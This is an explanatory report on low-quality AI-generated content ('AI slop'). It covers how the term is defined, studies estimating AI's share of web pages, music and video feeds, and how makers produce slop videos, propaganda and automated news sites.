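# Low-quality AI-generated videos and articles: why they spread, who believes them and what harm follows

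## What counts as low-quality AI-generated content

AI slop is the common name for content that people make in bulk with generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request) and publish with little care for quality or accuracy, usually to earn views or money. It ranges from cartoon cats to fake news bulletins. In a fairly typical example, an article with AI-generated pictures appeared in July 2025 on the website of Tasmania Tours, an Australian travel business. It recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, in Tasmania's remote north-east, as a "peaceful escape" with "therapeutic minerals", although Weldborough has never had hot springs.

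Tourists went looking for the hot springs, which don't exist. The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI* quotes a local hotel as saying they came "in droves", and the outdoor site We Are Explorers quotes the publican, Kristy Probert, as describing "a lot of people ringing and turning up". The company said the AI it uses to write promotional articles had "completely messed up", according to Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don't exist* (2026).

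If that explanation is honest, the article was misinformation, which is false or misleading content regardless of intent, but not disinformation, which is false content spread in order to deceive. The AI model presumably hallucinated the springs, meaning that it presented a false statement as fact. Slop overlaps with misinformation, but plenty of slop makes no claim that could be true or false.

The episode also helps to separate four quantities that discussions of slop tend to conflate: how much people produce, how much others see, how much they believe, and how much harm follows. In Tasmania the output was one web page with, presumably, a modest readership. Some readers believed it firmly enough to travel to a remote town, and the harm was a wasted trip and some nuisance at the hotel. A cat video with a hundred million views may score close to zero on belief and harm.

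### Where the boundary lies

Slop is hard to define because someone has to judge what counts as low quality. Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, defines it as low-quality digital content that people usually produce in quantity with AI (Fortune, 2025). The Australian Macquarie Dictionary, in its *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025), adds "often containing errors, and not requested by the user". Many people see slop without requesting it, in a feed that a recommendation system (the software that chooses and orders what each user sees) has filled for them.

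Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that a sharp line separates slop from other content. They treat slop as a family resemblance, a category whose members mostly look alike but which no formal test defines, and they propose three typical features. Superficial competence means that the content shows a skill a person would have needed training to acquire, but has little substance or intention to communicate. Their examples are the work memo with good grammar and "Shrimp Jesus", a photorealistic fusion of Christ and a crustacean. Asymmetric effort means that the maker typed an easy prompt and did little or none of the work the same output would have required without AI. Slop can still take some effort, as when a maker tries several prompts to get the right sloppy effect. Mass producibility means that the content suits large-scale production and distribution online,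 even if a particular item is for one person.

The hot springs article has all three, but none of them concerns truth. By this account an accurate article can be slop and a painstaking forgery is not, so counting slop does not measure how much content is false. Kommers and colleagues also object to the contempt built into the word. They argue that slop meets a real demand, and they compare it with kitsch, the formulaic popular art that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939. Later generations came to admire some kitsch.

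Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, base their definition on how people use the term "AI slop". They collected 516 posts and comments containing it from six Reddit forums, dating from January 2023 to October 2025, and sorted them by theme; a post could fall under more than one. Of these, 305 were about defects in the content itself, 110 complained about the platforms that promote it, 103 were about resisting it (blocking, boycotting, working out whom to blame), and 80 were about entertainment, since some posters enjoy it. From these themes Li and Banks derive a working definition of visual slop as "audience-contested, AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". A constitutional defect is a flaw in the content's makeup, whether in its anatomy, plot, morals, facts or origin. The platform logics are chiefly automation,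 monetisation (paying advertising or reward money to people who post) and the pursuit of engagement (measurable reactions such as watch time, likes, comments and shares).

Because the definition depends partly on the audience, the same clip can be slop to one viewer and a favourite to another. Several posters defended AI videos they enjoyed by denying that the label applied, and one asked why AI should be the only tool that is "disqualifying by default". Others rejected a picture because a machine had made it, even though they approved of its message. Visual flaws such as melted faces account for 108 entries and moral transgressions, including a good deal of cruelty to animals, for 92. Factual distortion accounts for only 39. These counts are weak evidence about public opinion, since the posters cared enough to write and already knew the term, and one researcher did the coding while the other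 reviewed it. Still, they suggest that people who say "slop" mostly mean ugly, cruel or senseless, and less often untrue.

Read literally, the definition would not count a fake bulletin as slop if its whole audience believed it, because nobody would contest it until an outsider noticed. A definition based on how content is produced (in bulk, with little care, usually for views or money) avoids this problem, so it is safer for studying what people believe.

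### Four uses of one method

Makers everywhere use much the same method, though for very different purposes. A language model writes the script or article, an image or video model illustrates it, a synthetic voice often reads it out, and the maker posts the result and starts on the next one.

Much of the output is harmless filler. Li and Banks describe a 60-second video in which a poor ginger cat saves up for a ring, loses his partner to a rich white cat and throws their framed photo to the floor with human fingers. It has drawn 186.5 million views. Viewers may find it funny or revolting, but it makes no factual claim that they could wrongly believe. *Prebunk* (2026), from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, covers a less clear-cut genre, AI videos of robots wrecking each other in an arena, which a viewer could mistake for a real competition. That viewer would hold a false belief but would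 probably never have occasion to act on it.

The Tasmanian hot springs are an example of careless error. The company wanted bookings, and an accurate list of attractions would have served it better. It published a false one, evidently because nobody checked it.

Invented news made for money relies on false claims to draw clicks. On 2 January 2026, a YouTube channel called Expert News posted a video that falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab placed the channel in a network of 26 in its report *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026). The network published in English and Russian, using AI-written scripts and synthetic voices, and five of the channels had AI presenters behind digital news desks. Many of the videos mixed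 invented events with summaries of real ones, in the same neutral tone. Video descriptions on at least one channel still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits.

The financial motive is an inference. DFRLab saw advertisements running on the videos but could not establish whether the channels belonged to YouTube's payment programme. The channels changed subject more or less together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and later Iran. This looks like a search for whatever draws the most engagement, though a paying sponsor might also explain it. Smith and Maitland (2025), in *Thousands of TikTok Deepfakes Are Attacking UK's Prime Minister and Government*, similarly judge that financial gain was the apparent motive behind 73 TikTok accounts that posted thousands of fake announcements by Keir Starmer, then the prime minister.

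Some low-quality AI-generated content is deliberate propaganda, which Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) named in *Slopaganda*. The most widely seen example of 2026 came from Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet that started in June 2025 with Farsi videos with human hosts, which drew few viewers. In March 2026 it switched to Lego-style AI animations in English that attacked President Trump's handling of the conflict with Iran. RRM Canada, a Canadian government team that tracks foreign information operations, estimates in *Explosive Media* that the outlet's audience was at least 83 million in that month alone, though the team sometimes counts users and sometimes views. RRM Canada judges that the outlet probably has ties to Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's national security council. Explosive Media denies any link to the state.

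Propaganda need not be disinformation. The Lego videos, for example, are not mistaken for real footage. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, found that creators in India wanted to persuade more than to deceive, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. Other propagandists use the same methods as click-farmers. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a review of influence campaigns for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels that combines AI voiceovers, stock pictures and sensational AI-generated thumbnails. Most of the campaigns in the review reached few real people, unlike the Lego videos. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy also found accounts on X using the same technique to push both pro-China and anti-China lines. They suspect a commercial operator with several clients,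 which would make it hard to separate commercial motives from political ones.

One method can serve all these purposes because no step depends on whether the content is true. A model describes nonexistent springs as fluently as real ones. Since one more video costs almost nothing, a maker can publish hundreds and rely on the few that become popular. In the network DFRLab studied, some videos had fewer than ten views and others had millions.

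A file can move from one category to another without anyone editing it. A clip of a ship vanishing under an enormous wave had been online since at least March 2026, and earlier copies carried an AI label. By October it was circulating as real, and Lead Stories debunked it in a *Fact Check* (2026). A video of an airliner spinning across a runway into other vehicles carried an AI label on TikTok, then appeared on X as a genuine accident, according to another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026). Reposting these clips without the label turned filler into misinformation, and whether it was also disinformation depends on what the reposter knew.

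### What "uncritical" means

Age and skill may well affect who believes slop, but "uncritical" describes a situation at least as much as a kind of person. People can be uncritical because they are scrolling fast, little depends on being right, and they don't usually check things in that setting. The same person may read a contract line by line in the afternoon and flick past forty videos in bed. Some of the Reddit posters in Li and Banks's sample described believers as gullible people, writing about tricked grandmothers and ruined children.

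In the airliner video, ground workers seem to disappear under the spinning plane and emerge unharmed moments later. Anyone watching twice could notice this, but few people scrolling a feed have a reason to watch twice. A mistaken belief about a distant runway accident does the viewer no harm, so failing to check may not be unreasonable. The Lego videos also gave viewers little reason to check, since people seldom fact-check jokes. RRM Canada cites DFRLab's view that the videos' humour drew in "politically uninvested people" who would otherwise have skipped anything about the war.

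The tourists at Weldborough fit the pattern only in part. They were planning a trip, so it mattered to them whether the information was accurate. But they read it on a tour company's own website, and tour companies can usually be trusted to know the places they sell trips to, so the tourists had no particular reason to doubt it. They could have checked it by asking the hotel.

View counts do not measure how many viewers believed a video. In *New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms* (2025), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes videos announcing fictional government measures, including a £500 "Christmas decoration tax". It acknowledges that some people may find such claims obviously false, and reports that the videos have had millions of views. Presumably some viewers believed the claims, some laughed, and many scrolled on before hearing them.

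### An old trade and a new word

Cheap, mass-produced filler existed before generative AI. Content farms publish large volumes of cheap material to collect advertising or platform income. By about 2010 they were hiring freelancers, sometimes for $3.50 an article, to write about whatever people were typing into search engines. Advertising earned the farm a little from each visit, whether or not the visitor learned anything. Paying writers set a minimum cost per page, and language models have removed most of that cost.

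Li and Banks trace the word "slop" to around 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. According to Merriam-Webster's account in Smithsonian magazine (2025), it meant soft mud in the 1700s, then food waste, and later anything of little value. During the 2010s, users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to lazily made films and other entertainment, so the insult was already in use when image generators became widely available in 2022. The programmer Simon Willison helped bring it to a wider public in 2024. Willison (2025) recalls in *2025 Word of the Year* that it lost Oxford's word of the year to "brain rot" in 2024.

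"Slop" and "AI slop" won several word of the year titles for 2025. Macquarie's committee and its public vote both picked "AI slop", according to The New Daily's *Macquarie's word of the year is a load of slop* (2025), while Merriam-Webster and The Economist chose "slop". The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" in January 2026, after including "AI slop" among its nominees a year earlier. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, notes that the word could by then stand on its own because people often assumed the AI part.

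## How much of it people are shown

Estimates of how much online content is AI-generated range from about 1% to 74%, mainly because researchers measure different things. Some measure the share of newly published articles or songs that AI made. Others measure the share of AI content in what a feed shows a particular user. A few measure the share of views, so a clip with a million plays counts a million times as much as a clip with one. News coverage often quotes a figure for publishing as if it described what people see.

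AI-generated music can make up a large share of uploads but a small share of listening. The French streaming service Deezer has run a detector for AI-generated music since January 2025. According to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026. They made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had rigged the plays, usually to collect royalties. If the same held in 2026, genuine listening to AI music might be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

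Detector error hardly affects this result, since by Deezer's account the tool misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human track in 10,000. Company policy has a larger effect, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and gives this as the reason for their low share of streams. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks by October 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). On a platform that recommends AI videos like any others, the gap between AI's share of uploads and its share of views would presumably be much smaller. Even on Deezer, AI tracks' share of listening has risen since November 2025, when they made up 34% of daily uploads and about 0.5% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

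Most listeners can encounter AI-generated music even if it makes up a small share of streams. Deezer (2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none. If 1 track in 100 were AI-made and listeners picked at random, a playlist of 100 tracks would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one AI track. Someone who swipes through 100 short videos in an evening would have the same chance of seeing an AI video if 1% of the feed were AI-made.

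### The share of what people publish

The best-known figure for text comes from Graphite, a marketing agency, which estimated in October 2025 that AI had written about 52% of new online articles as of May that year. Graphite ran a random sample of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, through Surfer, a detector that estimates how much of a text a person wrote. It counted an article as AI-generated if that estimate was half or less, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

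Some writers have overstated the figure. McCarty begins *Are Half Of All Online Articles Really AI-Generated?* by saying that "over half of the internet's content right now is AI-generated", and only later gives Graphite's much narrower claim about newly published articles. McCarty also points out that Common Crawl leaves out pages behind paywalls, which most online news outlets use. The sample therefore underrepresents the kind of article most likely to be written by a paid journalist.

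Detectors also make mistakes in both directions. Graphite's tests found that Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with AI. If p is the true share of AI articles, Surfer should therefore flag

0.994 × p + 0.042 × (1 − p)

of the sample. Setting this equal to 0.52 gives p ≈ 0.50, so the errors inflate the estimate by only about two percentage points. They matter far more where AI text is rare. On a group of sites where AI had written just 1% of the articles, the same detector would flag about 5%.

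Graphite has since repeated the study with 55,400 articles and three other detectors, each of which wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the older articles. In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the AI share of new articles reaches 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and levels off near 50% from early 2025, with 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. The earlier study's estimates were 3.3 points too high on average. The new figure could be somewhat low, because Graphite tested the detectors on unedited articles from three chatbots, and they might miss AI drafts that a person has rewritten. The study also covers only English-language pages that have a publication date and are tagged as articles.

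Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, got a much higher number by counting every page that contained any AI-generated text. Its study, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025), reports that 74.2% of 900,000 pages created in April 2025 met this test. According to the breakdown quoted in Gandon (2026), Ahrefs classed 2.5% of the pages as pure AI, 71.7% as a mixture and 25.8% as purely human, so nearly all of the 74% were mixed pages with unknown proportions of human and AI work. The test is also fragile, since one wrongly flagged passage may be enough to move a human page into the mixed group. Ahrefs used its own detector, which it was about to release to customers.

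Two independent counts from 2026 cover both old and new pages on the web at a given moment. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two detectors, one of them only for English, on 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They used pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, to measure the rate of false alarms for different languages, text lengths and kinds of site. They used texts of known origin to measure how much AI writing the detectors miss, then corrected for both errors with a statistical model. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

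This acceleration is hard to reconcile with Graphite's plateau. If AI's share of new articles has stayed at half, its share of all pages should keep rising as new pages are added, but there is no obvious reason for the rise to speed up. The two studies probably differ because Graphite looks at articles, while Visokay and colleagues include the websites of shops, clubs and small firms in every language, and count pages that AI merely edited. AI use may have levelled off in article publishing while still spreading elsewhere.

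The other count, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), was less than half as high. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Sampling only English pages cannot explain the lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for the AI text it missed, and the teams filtered and weighted their pages differently. The 14-point gap is many times the sampling error in either study, so the choice of method matters more here than sample size.

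A Pew Research Center study by Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on just over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. This is the figure to compare with Graphite's 50%, though Pew says only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Pew also cites a separate analysis of the Internet Archive that found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

Readers probably see less AI text than any of these figures suggest, because it is concentrated on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier of small businesses and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.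 Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about one in ten .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, roughly the rate at which their detector flagged pages from before ChatGPT. Graphite found in a companion study that people wrote 86% of the articles in top Google results and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. Graphite sells advice on search, so it has an interest in the subject, but its result fits the academic evidence on links.

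None of these studies measures quality or truth. They count a dog-walking service's home page as AI text if a chatbot tidied it, just as they count an AI-written page about hot springs that don't exist.

For video, even the share of published items that are AI-generated is unknown. The best figures are for how many videos people generate, and many of those never leave the maker's account. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos from text prompts in 2026. The lower figure is the sum of counts disclosed by six companies, and Grok Imagine accounts for 3.8 billion of it. The researchers' own measurements of two other services add up to about 133 million videos a year. On one of them, OpenAI's video app Sora, they recorded 3.3 million public videos in 54 days before OpenAI closed it. Nobody knows how many of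 the billions end up on YouTube or TikTok. TikTok said it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but calculating a share would also require the total number of videos on the platform.

### The share of what a feed shows

There seems to be no independent academic count of AI's share of video feeds. The figures that journalists quote come from Kapwing, which makes AI-powered video tools, as The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* notes. In October 2025, Kapwing's staff opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's vertical short videos. According to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, 104 of them, or 21%, were AI-generated. A new account has the advantage that its feed does not yet reflect the user's personal taste, but for the same reason it may look quite unlike an established user's feed.

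The usual formula for sampling error gives

0.208 ± 1.96 × √(0.208 × 0.792 / 500) = 0.208 ± 0.036,

or about 17% to 24%. This range covers only the luck of which 500 videos happened to appear, and it assumes that each one is an independent draw from a pool that stays the same throughout.

The AI-generated videos were not spread evenly through the feed. None of the first 16 videos was AI-generated. If each had had a 21% chance of being AI-generated, the probability of this would have been 0.792^16, or about 2%. The Decoder reports that the proportion climbed steadily after that, perhaps because YouTube was reacting to what the account had watched. The percentage might have been different after 100 videos or 1,000.

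The bigger problem is that Kapwing used one account. Feeds for new users may vary with the country, the day and the first few videos the person lingers on. If, for illustration, the AI share in a new user's feed typically differed from the average by 10 percentage points, a single account could easily be 20 points off, however many videos it was shown. Fifty accounts with 100 videos each would give a much better estimate than one account with 5,000.

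Someone also had to judge by eye which videos AI had made, and Kapwing does not report a second coder or any test of how often two people would agree. It also uses its labels inconsistently. In its YouTube report, Kapwing counts 104 AI-generated videos and, separately, 165 examples of "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical clips that are often but not always made with AI. In its later report on TikTok, it describes the same 104 videos as "AI brainrot". Kapwing sells video tools, so a striking number brings it publicity, although it is hard to see what it would gain by putting people off AI video.

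The highest figure comes from that later report, Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. In its data from May 2026, 294 of the first 500 videos on a new TikTok account, or 59%, were AI slop. (One heading in the report says "One in Three", which appears to be a mistake.) The sampling range is about 54% to 63%, with the same reservations. The definition adds another, because Kapwing counted every video with "obvious use of AI-generated visuals", along with low-quality compilations that clearly had AI scripts and voiceovers. A carefully researched history video with an AI presenter would therefore count as slop, while a convincing fake that the coder took for real footage would not. The first kind of error raises the figure and the second lowers it, and nobody knows which is larger.

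Kapwing says TikTok showed nearly three times as much slop as YouTube. The two tests were seven months apart, and AI video changes quickly, so some of the difference may be due to timing.

The report's category counts probably matter more for misinformation than its headline finding. Kapwing's staff also looked at 10,742 videos on TikTok's pages for popular hashtags, grouped into 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category, 35.0% in science and education, 33.8% in health and 33.5% in history, but only 1.6% in fitness, 1.5% in music and 1.3% in fashion. On #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop.

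Hashtag pages show what people find when they open a hashtag, not what their feed delivers, so Kapwing goes too far in treating 57.4% as the AI-generated share of all TikTok videos aimed at children. But the differences between categories are so large that they would probably remain with a better method. If so, AI video is most common in content for small children, who can hardly check anything, and in subjects where videos make factual claims. Kapwing did not check whether those claims were true.

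### The share of what people view

Kapwing found that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had 2.07 billion views, and that 11 slop channels among South Korea's top 100 trending channels had 8.45 billion between them. These figures can't be used to work out what share of people's viewing goes to slop without the total views for all channels.

A view-weighted sample avoids this problem because posts with more views are more likely to be selected, so the sample reflects what people watched. The most careful example is from SIMODS, a European project led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback to measure false and misleading content on large platforms. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (Science Feedback, 2026) reports the results of the project's second round.

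The team searched six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain for posts from October 2025, using around 100 keywords per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. For YouTube and TikTok, it also kept some posts from the three months before. The search found about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts, and the team drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, weighted by views, so that a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers labelled each post. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of them, and the two agreed in 85% of cases.

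For the main result, the team calculated misinformation posts as a share of all posts that were misinformation, credible or unverifiable (mostly opinion). That total excludes entertainment, posts labelled abusive and "borderline" posts, which feed a misleading story without stating a falsehood. The fact-checkers also noted which misinformation posts contained AI-generated images or video. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

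| Platform | Misinformation, as a share of posts on the five topics | AI-made, as a share of that misinformation | AI-made misinformation, as a share of posts on the five topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | about 6% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | about 1% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | about 2.3% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | about 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | about 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | none found | none found |

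The 24% for TikTok is a share of the misinformation, not of all TikTok videos. Out of 1,000 posts on these topics, weighted by views, about 250 contained misinformation, and about 60 of those had AI-generated images or video. The fact-checkers did not look for AI in the other 750, so these figures don't show how much of TikTok is AI-made, or whether AI videos are false more often than others. If AI had also made 24% of the accurate posts, AI videos would be as reliable as the rest.

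The AI percentages come from small numbers of posts. The fact-checkers had at most 2,000 usable posts per platform, so they could have found no more than about 120 AI-made items of misinformation on TikTok, 47 on YouTube and 4 on Instagram. The ranking of the platforms also partly reflects the format of their posts. The fact-checkers looked for AI only in pictures and video, because AI text is hard to spot by eye, so they would have counted a false post written by a chatbot on X as human-made.

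Other features of the design push the overall misinformation figures up. Half of the keywords were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants", and the other half were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers also dropped any keyword in the second half whose first 20 search results included no viral misinformation. The 25% for TikTok therefore applies to contentious topics, searched for partly with terms typical of false claims. An ordinary evening on TikTok would include far more videos on other subjects, such as dancing and cooking. Comparisons over time are more reliable because the method stayed much the same. TikTok's figure rose from about 20% in the first round, in spring 2025, to 25%, and YouTube's rose from about 8.5% to 12.3%.

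Health was the largest subject, making up 57% of the AI-made misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat claims that honey raises testosterone in humans, which no solid evidence supports. The video had 61,700 views and, like most of the AI-made misinformation in the sample, no AI label.

The AI-made misinformation in the sample had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. These views come from a few hundred posts at most, so the total for the four countries must be larger. Dividing them by the sample's 1.9 billion views would not give an accurate share, because popular posts were already more likely to enter the sample, so this would count their popularity twice. The percentages in the table avoid that problem, but they date from October 2025, before much of the growth in AI video.

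## How it is made and what it earns

Generative AI has hardly changed the steps in making a cheap video. Someone finds a subject that is drawing views, gets a script, adds a voice and pictures, picks a title and a thumbnail (the still image viewers click on), uploads the file, checks the viewing figures and starts again. AI now does most of the writing, speaking and filming. People still do much of the choosing, because a video on the wrong subject earns nothing even if it cost little to make.

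### From a borrowed script to a finished video

Harry Chang, a creator from New Zealand, used AI tools to make a TikTok advert for a liver supplement and explained how on YouTube in February 2026. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* describes how Chang took his topic and script from another account's video, then altered the words to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the remedy. He could have had a language model write a new script in seconds, but he presumably chose this one because it had already attracted viewers.

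AI tools did the work that used to need a studio, so nobody filmed or recorded anything. Google's video model Veo 3 generated a woman in a surgical mask pointing up at a stage, and HeyGen, a service that makes talking presenters, generated the woman standing on it. Chang still cast the speakers and edited the video. He picked the speaker's voice from a list he had prepared, using the speech generator ElevenLabs, and matched sound to pictures in CapCut, a video editor. The video had 1.3 million views on TikTok.

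Mark Lawrence Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes cartoons about a kitten and its muscular father. He told the US public broadcaster NPR that he thinks up the stories himself and goes with whatever he finds funny, according to MPR News' *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views* (2025). He creates the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with the video generator KlingAI, and puts the clips together in other software. Each clip takes an hour or two, and he makes one or two a day.

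AI can also write the title and draw the thumbnail. The maker mostly contributes a sense of what has worked before. Daniel Rusnok, a software engineer who makes short videos about Czech history, found that his four most viewed videos all had titles about a person or place in danger. The top one had 745 views, so this is thin evidence, but the political channels described below use the same technique much more crudely.

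Uploading is easy to automate, and the platforms supply the viewing figures. Rusnok tried removing people altogether on a second channel. For three and a half weeks, AI picked the topics, wrote the scripts and made the videos, and nobody watched them before they were published. *How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel* (Karo and Rusnok, 2026) reports that the 42 videos drew 1,609 views in total, about 38 each, and earned nothing. Rusnok blames the lack of human judgement, but he sells a video tool that keeps the user in charge, and his history channel also earned nothing even though he approved every storyboard. The experiment shows only that a fully automatic channel is easy to run and can easily go unwatched.

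Commercial operations keep a person involved but give them very little time. Rosabella, the supplement brand in Chang's advert, listed a job for a video editor who would produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts and styles, or one every 48 minutes in an eight-hour day.

### A political network with hired presenters

One American network used real people as presenters. Its YouTube channels, about a dozen of them, each appeared to belong to an ordinary person fed up with Democratic politicians. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an investigation for the news site Semafor, found that "William", who spoke from a kitchen table, and "Omar", who said he lived in New York, were both actors. By then the network had drawn more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments on YouTube in a few months. One of William's videos, about the singer Taylor Swift and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani,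 had more than 474,000 views.

Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made video, had noticed the channels in the spring. Most of the AI news videos it followed used artificial presenters. These channels used human presenters, but their scripts were unusually similar. Seven accounts used the line "here's the part that should stop you cold", and five told viewers that some sum was "not a rounding error". Ten channels used the same piece of music. The people behind the personas also made mistakes. One channel's web page linked to another channel for no apparent reason, and the presenter of a third once called himself by the wrong name.

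The titles followed a formula, usually a Democrat's name followed by a verb in capitals such as PANICS or CRIES. Most of the videos dealt with real events, but the titles often did not match them. One title said Mamdani was panicking because Hilton had deliberately shut $800 million worth of New York hotels. The video did not mention any panic and claimed the opposite.

The evidence that AI wrote the scripts is good but indirect. An AI detector rated the descriptions under William's videos as entirely machine-made, but those are not the scripts. A human writer with a template could also have produced the repeated phrases, though probably not so cheaply. One presenter said he used AI on some of his videos and sent the editing to people in the Philippines.

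He also said that the channels were his own and expressed his own opinions. But the actor who played William told Semafor that the videos were "paid ads", that he had gone through a broker called Casgains, and that he did not know who was ultimately paying him. Casgains is the name of an earlier YouTube venture by Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate who founded a company called Virelox. Semafor also found a Casgains-branded online dashboard that tracked views for William, Omar and several of the other channels and labelled them "anti-Dem".

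Virelox had been advertising for presenters. In a July 2026 casting call, it asked for people who could return each video within 24 hours and had their own camera, microphone and lights. In another, it offered African American men $26 a video to record news commentary. Presenters also did a little of the editing. Riddance believes that the network used real people to avoid the labels YouTube puts on AI-made video.

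Chan had described the method on social media, where he called the presenters "ghost creators". He wrote that he had more than 106 YouTube accounts running and was creating an average of two new channels a day, with a heavy emphasis on AI. Having many channels protected him when some were lost. He said he had lost 95% of his channels one January, and that no single problem would "knock the tower down". Chan was selling a service, so these figures may be inflated.

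Political slant seems to have depended on view counts. One channel, Felmon's Talk Show, started out attacking President Trump, and a video about Trump's lawyer at the Supreme Court got about 129,000 views. Then fewer of its videos took off, and in May 2026 it stopped posting. A few weeks later its host was appearing in daily videos criticizing Democrats on a pro-Trump channel called New York Reports. It is not certain that one company was behind both channels, because Chan says that Virelox has no connection with New York Reports and does not know who ran it.

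Chan also denies most of the rest. He told Semafor that Virelox is an independent publisher with more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts, that it does not work for campaigns, political groups or paying clients, and that it uses no AI presenters or automated spam accounts. Semafor did not accuse the network of using AI presenters, so that denial is consistent with its investigation. His claim that Virelox does not work for paying clients is hard to reconcile with his own posts, in which he claimed that companies paid him to promote their apps. He did not answer Semafor's detailed follow-up questions, and the company took down its website a few days later.

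People close to Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California and a frequent target of such videos, had privately suspected a foreign government of being behind them. Tani concludes that Chan was after advertising money and followed the audience. Felmon's change of sides fits that explanation better than a political plan, but the casting calls and the dashboard, the only documents Semafor cites that might show who paid for what, don't settle the question.

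### Websites that write themselves

An article site needs fewer steps than a video channel, and software can do nearly all of them. Search Engine World's *French AI Content Farms At Scale Found in Google News* describes the usual sequence. A language model writes a topical story, a second pass makes it sound like journalism, and stock or generated pictures go beside it. The operator publishes it on one of many copies of the same site, built with WordPress, the most common software for running websites. A program adds the headings, tags and internal links that help a page rank in search. In 2024 a reporter at 404 Media built such a site, Prototype.Press, and published dozens of articles in a week "without lifting a finger". The articles were short, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, accurate.

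Finding a topic usually means taking someone else's story. Jean-Marc Manach, an investigative journalist at the French technology site Next, began tracking AI-generated news sites in 2024 after his news alerts led him to articles credited to journalists who did not exist. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that many of the texts were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or paraphrases of French reporting. People still decide which sites to copy, register the new sites' addresses and find buyers for whatever those sites sell.

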